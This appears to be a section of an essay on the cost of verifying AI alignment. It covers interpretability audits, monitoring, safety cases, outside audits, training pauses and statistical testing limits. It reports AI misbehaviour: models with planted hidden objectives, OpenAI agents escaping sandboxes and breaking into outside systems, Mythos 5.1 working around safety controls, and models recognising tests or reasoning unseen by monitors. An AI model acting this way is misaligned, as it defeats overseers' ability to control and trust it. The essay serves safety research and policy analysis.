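Interpretability audits are attractive mainly because a model that suspects it is being tested can change its behaviour, but may have much less control over the internal activity that produces that behaviour. In the best-known trial, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a model a bad objective and asked teams to find it.

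The model's aim was to please reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. The researchers trained it on documents about invented flaws in these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. The model also exploited other flaws without having been rewarded for it, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim and not just a set of habits.

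Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the objective.

If each team had five members, an invented figure, three days of their time at $200 an hour would cost $24,000 per team. That is very little for an answer to such an important question, but it leaves out a lot of preparation. Some teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can often label, and someone has to train these beforehand. Others searched the training data, which contained documents about the flaws the model was exploiting. If an aim arose by accident, there might be no such documents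 to find. The teams also had good reason to think there was something to find, whereas an auditor of a new commercial model does not know whether there is.

### Auditors that are themselves AI systems

Staff time is the largest part of that price, so researchers have tried to automate the work. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave AI agents the same kind of task. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

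That is well short of the human teams' three out of four, though four teams are too few to establish a rate. The agents' advantage is that they can repeat an investigation with almost no staff. If an agent read 5 million tokens and wrote 200,000 in one investigation, the investigation would cost $48 at the Mythos 5.2 list price. A hundred would cost $4,800, though someone would still have to decide which of the reports to believe.

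Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a benchmark for automated audits made up of 56 models with planted behaviours that the models do not admit to when asked. Tools that worked well when tested alone often failed to help an investigating agent, and the agent did best with tools that only prompt the model and read its answers. How easily the agent found a behaviour also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it, so the success rate on one set of planted behaviours may not predict the rate on another.

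Another tool for examining a model's internal activity has given more encouraging results. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates this activity into ordinary sentences, using two copies of the model. The first learns to describe a snapshot of the activity in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description must contain more information about the snapshot.

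On a benchmark in which agents had to investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish, agents with these translations outperformed the alternatives. They could succeed without access to the model's training data, which was one of the advantages the successful human teams had in 2025. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the translations also helped diagnose unsafe behaviour and revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

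The method has a large fixed cost because the developer has to train two more models, each as big as the one it wants to study. The training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by independent methods, which adds to the cost.

Some inspections avoid the extra training by working directly with a model's neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The comparison works only if the auditor has the original model and trusts it to be free of those behaviours.

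### What Anthropic expects from interpretability

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain completely how a neural network works, by breaking it into parts and showing how the parts combine to produce behaviour. Such an explanation would be the ideal audit because it would reveal any hidden aim. A complete explanation has proved difficult, and in December 2026 the team described a change of course in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It said it was now concentrating on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

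Part of the reason is that the cheaper methods are getting worse. Reading a model's written reasoning costs little, but Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A developer that loses this evidence has to replace it with a more expensive kind.

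Translating a model's internal activity into text is the most promising replacement so far, and Anthropic already bases some monitors of its deployed models on such tools. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In an estimate of the alignment tax, interpretability therefore mostly adds to the cost of behavioural testing and does not yet replace that testing.

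### What the developer has bought

Evaluations and interpretability audits establish the most when they find a problem. One well-documented transcript is enough to show that a model can misbehave in a certain way, even if many others are clean, but it may not show why the model did so. When Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, the company judged that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks and had no independent goal. An interpretability audit can sometimes settle such questions because it gives evidence of what the model was representing internally when it acted.

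A clean result is weaker evidence than a detected fault, and how much weaker depends on how often the check misses real faults. Auditors can estimate that rate by testing the check on models with deliberately planted objectives. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden aim, and commissions an automated audit that finds 42% of such aims and never raises a false alarm. A clean report lowers the chance to about 6%. If the audit found 90% of such aims, a clean report would lower it to about 1%. In both cases the developer is assuming that real aims are as easy to find as planted ones, which is probably too optimistic.

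Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. It bases this conclusion on the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misalignment in experiments, and an examination of how Anthropic trained the models. The assessment alone supports only the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely". The report also lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

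No formula turns all this evidence into a rating, so a developer that pays for another evaluation cannot say exactly how much confidence it has gained. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", although he thinks this usually leads to good decisions and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low.

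It is easier to show that a check led to a repair. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, calls Siren a check that every new Claude model must pass, but O'Rahilly and Kaviani present it more as a way of finding behaviour to correct, and they used it to test remedies. Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the instructions described the sandbox and its rules and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. Adding a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action reduced the most serious kind of misuse to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. By the rule for mixed costs, whatever Anthropic would have paid for that diagnosis anyway is a building cost.

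Interpretability can also reveal that an earlier fix did not work. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, and then check whether it can still answer questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer that had tested only the model's answers would have concluded that the problem was solved.

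## What safety cases, outside audits and delays cost

A developer that has paid for evaluations and interpretability audits still has to decide what to do with the results, and usually has to persuade somebody else that the decision is sound. A safety case helps with both. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used safety cases first. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues worked out how to apply them to advanced AI, and much of the later work builds on that paper.

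Writing a safety case costs less than gathering the evidence for it, and can also cost less than outside review or delays. If five people spent three months writing one at $200 an hour, again an invented rate, it would cost about $520,000. That is less than 2% of the $30 million that the developer in the invented ledger spent on evaluations, audits and a safety case.

### From a top claim to its evidence

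A safety case starts from a top claim, such as that a model will not cause a catastrophe if a company's own staff use it for programming. The writers split this into subclaims and give evidence for each. They also look for defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim. If the evidence is that a model passed a thousand tests of honesty, one defeater is that it may have recognised that it was being tested. The writers then have to find evidence against the defeater or make a weaker claim.

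The top claim of a safety case has to specify what the system will be used for and what standard of safety it must meet. A case that a system is safe for programming is little evidence that it is safe for running a power station. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what risk is acceptable before the argument can begin.

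*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, shows what such an argument might look like for misalignment risk. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, perhaps by producing false results. The agent may be too capable for people to judge its work directly, so the company trains it through debate. An equally capable system points out flaws in the agent's answers, and a judge decides which side to believe, in the hope that honest answers win.

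The argument that the agent will not sabotage the research depends on four subclaims. The table gives one doubt about each and the main things a company would have to pay for.

| Subclaim | A doubt that could defeat it | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | It held back during training, so its scores are misleading | A lot of computing power, plus unsolved research on how to guarantee that the agent tried enough strategies |
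| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | A dishonest debater wins with an argument so tangled that nobody can find the flaw | Unsolved research, both theoretical and experimental |
| The agent will not become much less honest in use | Its new tasks differ from those it trained on | Further training for as long as the company uses the agent |
| The setting can tolerate some errors | A few wrong answers at a bad moment do most of the harm | A study of how staff use the agent, and a ban on uses where one error could be disastrous |

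Computing power for training is probably the largest expense, because every practice question needs a whole debate and training continues after deployment. If researchers could establish the link from good debating to honesty, it might be cheap to reuse, but they have not. Buhl and colleagues present their work as a sketch with open problems, so companies do not yet have a finished version to use.

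Much of the spending behind this safety case would not be a verification cost. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest, and the company would need it even if an infallible adviser could judge the result. The company could lift its ban on risky uses if everybody knew that the agent was aligned, so the value of the forgone uses is a verification cost, even though it never appears on an invoice.

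### What an outside auditor can conclude

A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in concluding that its system is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent auditors check developers' claims using non-public information, and proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit provides.

| Level | What an auditor could conclude | Can anyone do it yet? | Rough price |
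|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Whether claims about a particular system hold up, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes, it matches the best current practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | How well the company manages its risks as a whole, with more access and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | The same kind of thing, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | No | Several million dollars a year |
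| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No | Several million dollars a year |

These prices are rough and become more speculative further down the table. AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, so no established market exists for anything above it. The figures for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are guesses about a service nobody can perform yet, and they leave out the research needed to make it possible. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments, philanthropists and AI companies fund that research.

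Audit fees are small compared with the cost of training a very large model. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the Illinois law, would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million if each chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour, which are round numbers chosen for illustration. An AAL-1 audit would add 0.2% to 0.4% to that cost, and a $1 million AAL-2 audit about 0.7%. Even $5 million a year for one of the upper levels would add only 3.6%, or less if the company trained several models that year. For a run a tenth of that size, these percentages would be ten times as large. However, developers also pay for salaries, experiments and failed runs, so audit fees are a smaller share of their total spending.

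However, only part of an audit fee may belong in the alignment tax. Under this plan, auditors would examine four kinds of risk: misuse by people, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Unintended behaviour includes both misalignment and ordinary unreliability. If an auditor spent 40% of a $1 million audit checking for misalignment, $400,000 would count towards the tax, minus the cost of any checks the law required of every competitor.

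Even an AAL-4 audit would rule out significant deception by the company but not by the model. Like the audits that Illinois will require, it could find no problems even if the model had hidden its aims during the evaluations.

The audited company also has to pay for the staff and facilities that auditors need. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilot assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include a secure place to work on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees, and procedures for settling disputes and publishing results. If ten employees each spent a month helping auditors, at the same invented $200 an hour, their time would cost about $350,000, comparable to the price of an AAL-1 audit.

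### OpenAI's two pauses

Delays can cost far more than auditors. OpenAI twice paused some of its most advanced training in 2026, but most of that time seems to have gone on something other than checking alignment, so counting both pauses entirely as a cost of verification would probably overstate it.

In July, OpenAI's models evaded the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had since paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring to more work.

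Strengthening an environment is containment, which limits the damage a misaligned model could do but provides no evidence of whether the model is misaligned. Attacking the environment tests the containment rather than the model's alignment. The wider monitoring comes closest to verification because it gives staff evidence of how models behave. OpenAI did not break down the two weeks by task, so any split is a guess, but containment was probably the largest part.

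The same announcement describes another delay that was more clearly for checking. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale to assess their behaviour, test its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". If the adviser could have vouched for those smaller models, much of that wait would have been unnecessary.

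The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an agent on a training task that involved searching for information found a flaw in how its environment looked up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within fifteen minutes. A person began to investigate three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after about two and a half hours.

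Detection therefore took less than three hours of an eleven-day pause. OpenAI spent the pause tracing the cause and adding blocks at two independent layers, so nearly all of it went to repairing containment. Just before the pause became public, OpenAI disclosed other incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites, and some of the time may have gone to those too. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported at the time that training would resume only when the company was confident it had "additional safeguards", which are still mostly repairs.

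Repairs to containment are hard to classify because they neither make a model aligned nor verify that it is. They would still be needed with the adviser, who can judge only finished models, because a model in training may not yet have learned to behave. Under the sorting rule, they therefore count as building costs, part of what it takes to produce an aligned system without an accident on the way. Listing them separately is clearer, since a reader who saw a large building cost might otherwise conclude that alignment training was expensive.

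Part of that line belongs in the baseline. Even a careless developer does not want its models breaking into other companies, if only because of the legal consequences. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from test environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A careless rival would presumably have made the cheapest repair that kept it out of court, so only the time beyond what that repair would have taken counts toward the tax.

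Release delays also mix the cost of verifying alignment with other costs. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. Tests for such abilities measure what a model can do, whatever its aims. They would be useful even if everyone knew that Astra was aligned, because a criminal could misuse it. In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Time spent correcting such behaviour is a building cost, while time spent finding it or confirming the correction is mostly a verification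 cost.

| Delay | Main use of the time | Where most of it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks without reinforcement learning, disclosed in August | Stronger research environments, attacks on them, wider monitoring | Containment, with some verification |
| Largest training run on hold | Smaller runs and evaluations | Verification |
| 20 September to 1 October | Tracing and closing a path to the internet | Containment |
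| Astra slowed in August | Tests of hacking ability, tighter security | Outside the alignment tax, or containment |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | More time to meet the standard for authorised behaviour | Building and verification, in unknown shares |

### Reviews between one stage and the next

OpenAI has since made some of this checking routine. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, sets out a policy under which a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. EconoTimes reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move.

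During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Before staff can use the model outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of real programming work. Before release, it runs more evaluations, reviews alerts from staff use, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models, as 日本時事新聞 describes.

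Verifying a model through a trial period with staff costs little, because the staff are doing useful work anyway. The trial delays release only if it lasts longer than the one the company would have run without any concern about alignment. Many software companies test products on their own employees first, so some of the trial period should not count toward the alignment tax.

OpenAI has been more tentative about safety cases. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that each new level of capability makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power difficult to match. For now, an account of OpenAI's costs should include safety documentation and reviews, but it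 would be premature to price them as finished safety cases.

Stricter demands for evidence slow releases, as the company admits, though it says they also give it more confidence to proceed.

### What a few weeks are worth

Suppose a new model would add $15 million a week to a company's profit compared with the model it replaces. The company hires an auditor for $1 million and holds the release for three weeks until the report arrives. The wait costs $45 million, 45 times the fee. At that rate, a delay of about eleven hours costs as much as the auditor.

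All these figures are invented, and the result depends on what else is happening. Each row of the next table shows the example with one change.

| Change | Cost of the wait |
|---|---|
| No change | $45 million |
| For two of the three weeks, the company was still finishing other work needed for the release | $15 million |
| Every rival waits too, and $9 million of the weekly gain would have come from rivals' customers | $18 million |
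| The next model, which would add another $15 million a week, also arrives three weeks late | $90 million |

The row about rivals helps explain why OpenAI wants common limits for all developers. The company said its own pause in training and evaluation had a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Even when a delay is shared and nobody gains an advantage, customers get the better models later, so $18 million of the cost remains in the example.

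When delay costs this much, a faster audit may be worth a higher fee. If adding a second team doubled the fee to $2 million and halved the wait, the company would spend an extra $1 million to save $22.5 million. Starting the audit before training finishes would also shorten the wait, but the auditor would be examining a version that the company might later change, and would have to repeat some of the work.

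A pause in training may also leave chips idle. At $2 an hour each, 50,000 idle chips cost $16.8 million a week. A company can reduce this cost by giving the chips other work. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the newly secured environments first, so that research could restart while other projects waited. The cost of a pause should include only the chips that had nothing useful to do, and should not count them separately if the estimate of lost profit already includes them.

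### What a developer can reuse

Some of these costs would be lower for the second model. A developer can reuse the structure of a safety case, and could reuse a proof that good debaters are honest if someone found one. OpenAI will not have to rebuild the system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Companies can also keep their procedures for admitting auditors and automate parts of the audit.

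Evidence about a particular model is harder to reuse. In the debate example, a company would have to show again that each new agent had become good at debate, and study whether errors were tolerable in each new use. Even evidence about an unchanged model can go out of date, because the software around it and the ways people use it may change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest periodically examining slow-moving matters such as a company's governance, reviewing major events such as releases or serious incidents as they happen, and using automated monitoring for the parts that change fastest.

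Automated monitoring saves staff time but uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI's system examines a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company puts the overhead at about 20% of the inference computing (what models use to produce output) that it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. If a training run included $50 million of monitored inference, monitoring would cost $10 million, as much as ten AAL-2 audits at the lowest price. The cost grows with the amount of training, and some of it pays for catching escapes, which is containment.

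Suppose a developer spends $12 million on reusable methods and facilities, then $4 million checking each model. If the full $12 million is charged to the first model, checking that model costs $16 million, but the average over four models is $7 million. If the third model is so much more capable that the developer has to redo half of the reusable work, the average rises to $8.5 million.

OpenAI's containment work shows why such rework is likely. The company uses its strongest models to attack its own barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. A barrier that stopped one generation of models may not stop the next, so this testing has to continue. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge, so a budget for several models needs an allowance for unscheduled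 pauses.

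## How the cost grows with the confidence demanded

The cost of verification depends on the claim a developer wants to verify and how confident it needs to be. If a model summarises documents and a person checks the summaries, the developer may only need to know that the model misbehaves in fewer than 1 task in 100. For a model that handles ten million tasks a day, that rate would allow up to 100,000 incidents a day, so its developer will want to verify a much lower rate.

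### The rule of three

Suppose a developer tests a model *n* times and it never misbehaves. The model could still have a fault that happened not to show. If it misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, then

chance of a clean result = (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At the usual 95% confidence level, the developer rules out any value of *p* so high that a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest value that survives is the one for which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

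upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to bound the failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and about 3 million to bound it below 1 in a million. At a hypothetical price of $2 a trial, the first claim costs $60,000 and the second $6 million, although the model is the same.

For a confidence level *C* other than 95%, −ln(1 − *C*) replaces the 3. The table gives the cost of testing at $2 a trial.

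| Claim about the failure rate | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | $14,000 | $60,000 | $92,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | $1.4 million | $6 million | $9.2 million |
| Below 1 in 100 million | $139 million | $600 million | $921 million |

Verifying a stronger claim adds far more to the cost than demanding more confidence in the same claim. Making the bound a hundred times lower multiplies the cost by a hundred, but going from 95% to 99% confidence raises it by only about 50%.

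These figures are minimums, because they assume that the model never misbehaves during the trials. If it misbehaves once, the developer needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to support the claim of 1 in 10,000. If the developer retrains the model to remove the fault, the count has to start again because the earlier trials tested a different model. A model also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. One that misbehaves once in 20,000 tasks has half the claimed failure rate, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

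Medical researchers use the same rule when a feared side effect never appears in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much for AI. If the grader detects only half of a model's failures, 30,000 apparently clean trials support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000.

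### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone audited a language model. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

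In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies would cut the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

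Butler and Finelli also considered a quicker method, in which programmers remove bugs as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement so far. They applied it to records of six real programs. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, because the bugs that remain after long testing rarely cause failures.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty in terms of belief. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of operation without failure to have an even chance of seeing a billion more.

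The question reached a wider public with self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate matched or beat the rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. The table gives their results at 95% confidence.

| What the test would show | Miles | Time for 100 cars driving day and night |
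|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The death rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 500 years |
| The rate of reported injuries is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody is hurt | 3.9 million | 2 months |

The first row, for a fleet with no deaths, uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the death rate to get about 275 million miles. The next two rows are much larger because those tests require the fleet to accumulate deaths. At the rates Kalra and Paddock assumed, about a hundred people would die during the 11-billion-mile test. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes even more miles for safer cars, since there are fewer deaths to count. Showing that cars are safer than human drivers also takes more miles when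 the improvement is smaller, with 215 billion needed if it is 5% instead of 20%. Injuries are common enough for a two-month test to be informative, so whether testing is feasible depends heavily on which harm the claim is about.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) rejects other writers' use of the 1993 results as proof of a fixed limit on what testing can establish. Whether a test is feasible depends on the claim, the confidence demanded and the available funds, and cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. The doubt is then whether the simulation is accurate and its results are judged correctly. The same is true of language models. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, and $6 million is well within a large company's budget. Running enough trials is therefore easier for AI than it was for aircraft, though it is harder to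 establish what the trials prove.

### Wang's verification tax

Some claims become expensive faster than the rule of three implies. Wang's "verification tax" concerns one of them, a claim about calibration. If a model is 90% confident in each of a set of answers but gets only 80% of them right, there is a gap of 10 percentage points. The calibration error is the average size of this gap over all the model's answers. Wang proves that even the best method of estimating it from a random sample can, in the worst case, be wrong by roughly

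(*L*ε ÷ *m*)<sup>1/3</sup>

where

- ε is the model's error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong;
- *m* is the number of sampled answers that somebody has marked right or wrong;
- *L* limits how sharply the gap can change as the model's confidence changes. If *L* is 2, moving from 80% to 81% confidence can change the gap by at most 2 percentage points.

The cube root comes from balancing two sources of error. An auditor sorts the answers into *B* groups by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each group. If the groups are wide, overconfidence in one part of a group can cancel underconfidence in another, causing an error of up to about *L* ÷ *B*. If they are narrow, each contains few answers, and chance causes an error of about √(ε*B* ÷ *m*). The best number of groups, *B* = (*L*²*m* ÷ ε)<sup>1/3</sup>, makes these errors equal. Dividing *L* by that number gives Wang's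 formula. The harder part of the proof shows that no method could do substantially better.

In the formula, a lower error rate makes the estimate more precise, but the uncertainty shrinks more slowly than the error rate. Wang therefore concludes that better models are harder to audit. The next table applies the formula to a test of 14,042 questions, the size of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, with *L* set at 1.4.

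| Model's error rate | Uncertainty in the calibration error | Uncertainty as a share of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2.5 points | 16% |
| 1% | 1.0 point | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.46 points | 460% |

The test is fairly informative for the weakest of these models, but for the best one, the uncertainty is more than four times the model's error rate. The test therefore could not establish whether the best model's confidence was slightly or badly wrong by the standards of such an accurate model.

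Detecting a problem is much cheaper than measuring it. To tell a perfectly calibrated model from one whose gap is as large as its error rate, an auditor needs about 1 ÷ ε marked answers. This threshold resembles the rule of three, because a smaller sample will often contain no errors at all. To estimate the calibration error with an uncertainty no larger than the error rate, the auditor needs about *L* ÷ ε² answers. With an error rate of 0.1% and *L* equal to 1, detection takes about 1,000 answers and estimation about a million. (Both figures leave out constant factors.)

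Someone also has to determine which answers are right. Wang shows that a well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one could produce identical answers with identical confidence, so an auditor who looks only at the outputs cannot tell them apart. Asking a second AI model to judge the answers does not solve this problem if the judge has no access to the truth. That is a worst case. A judge that knows the subject will often do better, but the auditor then has to establish how far to trust it.

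The theorem assumes that the gap changes smoothly with confidence, covers only one measure of calibration, and leaves a small logarithmic difference between the best known method and the proven limit. More importantly, calibration is different from alignment, because a model that tries to help can be overconfident and one with bad aims can be perfectly calibrated.

Extending the result to alignment would therefore require a further argument, which seems to fail for a simple rate of misbehaviour. Kalra and Paddock's method takes about 96 ÷ ε trials to estimate any rare rate ε to within 20%. Halving the rate doubles that number, whereas it would quadruple Wang's. The theorem fits better where a monitor scores each of a model's actions for how suspicious it looks. A developer that uses those scores to decide what to block has to know how often actions with each score are harmful, which is a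 question about calibration.

### Where the assumptions fail for alignment

The rule of three depends on independent trials, and alignment tests often repeat a limited number of scenarios. Running one scenario a hundred times shows how much the model's behaviour varies in that scenario, but may reveal little about others. If each scenario has *k* runs and the correlation between their results is ρ, a standard correction is

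effective number of trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

The table applies it to 300 scenarios run 100 times each, with no misbehaviour in any of the 30,000 trials.

| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Effective trials | 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 594 | About 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

If no failures occur, the developer cannot tell which row applies, because estimating the correlation requires some failures. The same problem arose in the trials behind *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, where many children received the varnish several times and none had a bad reaction related to it. The researchers therefore calculated separate bounds for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

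The safest remedy is to build a new scenario for every trial, but that is much more expensive. In the invented budget for an evaluation like Siren, engineers spent $400,000 building about 1,700 scenarios, or about $235 each. At that rate, building 30,000 scenarios would cost about $7.1 million, compared with $60,000 to run 30,000 trials at $2 each.

Tests also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. If the tests omit the kinds of task that make up 1% of a model's real use, a model that never fails on the other 99% could still fail about 1% of the time overall. Another million trials of the familiar kinds would not lower that figure. The developer would have to identify the missing kinds of task, and users keep inventing new ones.

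Evaluation awareness can defeat the rule altogether, since a misaligned model that recognises every test could pass 3 million trials as easily as 30,000.

### Ways to lower the price

The rule of three requires so much testing largely because it leaves out everything the developer already knows, including how the system was built. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's method, the observer treats earlier evidence as a number of hours of running without failure and adds them to the hours of testing. If a developer wants an even chance of a million hours without failure and can test for only 1,000, earlier evidence has to supply the other 999,000. That evidence needs a very good justification, because almost all the confidence comes from it.

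A developer's record with a training method is the obvious place to look for one, but it supports less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer who starts with no opinion about a method and sees it succeed *n* times out of *n*:

chance that the next attempt succeeds = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives a 90% chance that a ninth model is aligned after eight aligned models in a row. Even that figure assumes that the ninth is the same sort of system as the others and that somebody knows the first eight were aligned. Anthropic was less confident of the first assumption for Mythos Preview.

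In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini suggested treating good engineering practice as evidence that a system has no faults, rather than as evidence that its failure rate is below some number. This can make testing much cheaper. Suppose a training method produces a model with no hidden fault nine times in ten, and that any fault shows in 1 task in 1,000. Then 3,000 clean trials, which cost $6,000, reduce the chance of a fault from 10% to about half a percent. But if the fault shows in only 1 task in a million, the same trials leave the chance at almost 10%. The saving therefore depends on knowing how often a fault would show, and a misaligned model might misbehave only when a rare opportunity arises.

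Testers can try to make each trial more informative by tempting the model to misbehave. If a set of tempting scenarios made misbehaviour exactly 100 times as likely as in ordinary use, 300 clean trials would support the same claim as 30,000 ordinary ones. Engineers similarly put mechanical parts under more stress than they will meet in service. Littlewood and Strigini objected that software usually has no identifiable stress to increase. The same objection applies to models, since nobody knows how much a given temptation raises the rate of misbehaviour, and it may not raise it at all for a fault that the testers did not imagine. Tempting scenarios are therefore an efficient way to find faults but a poor basis for a numerical bound on the rate.

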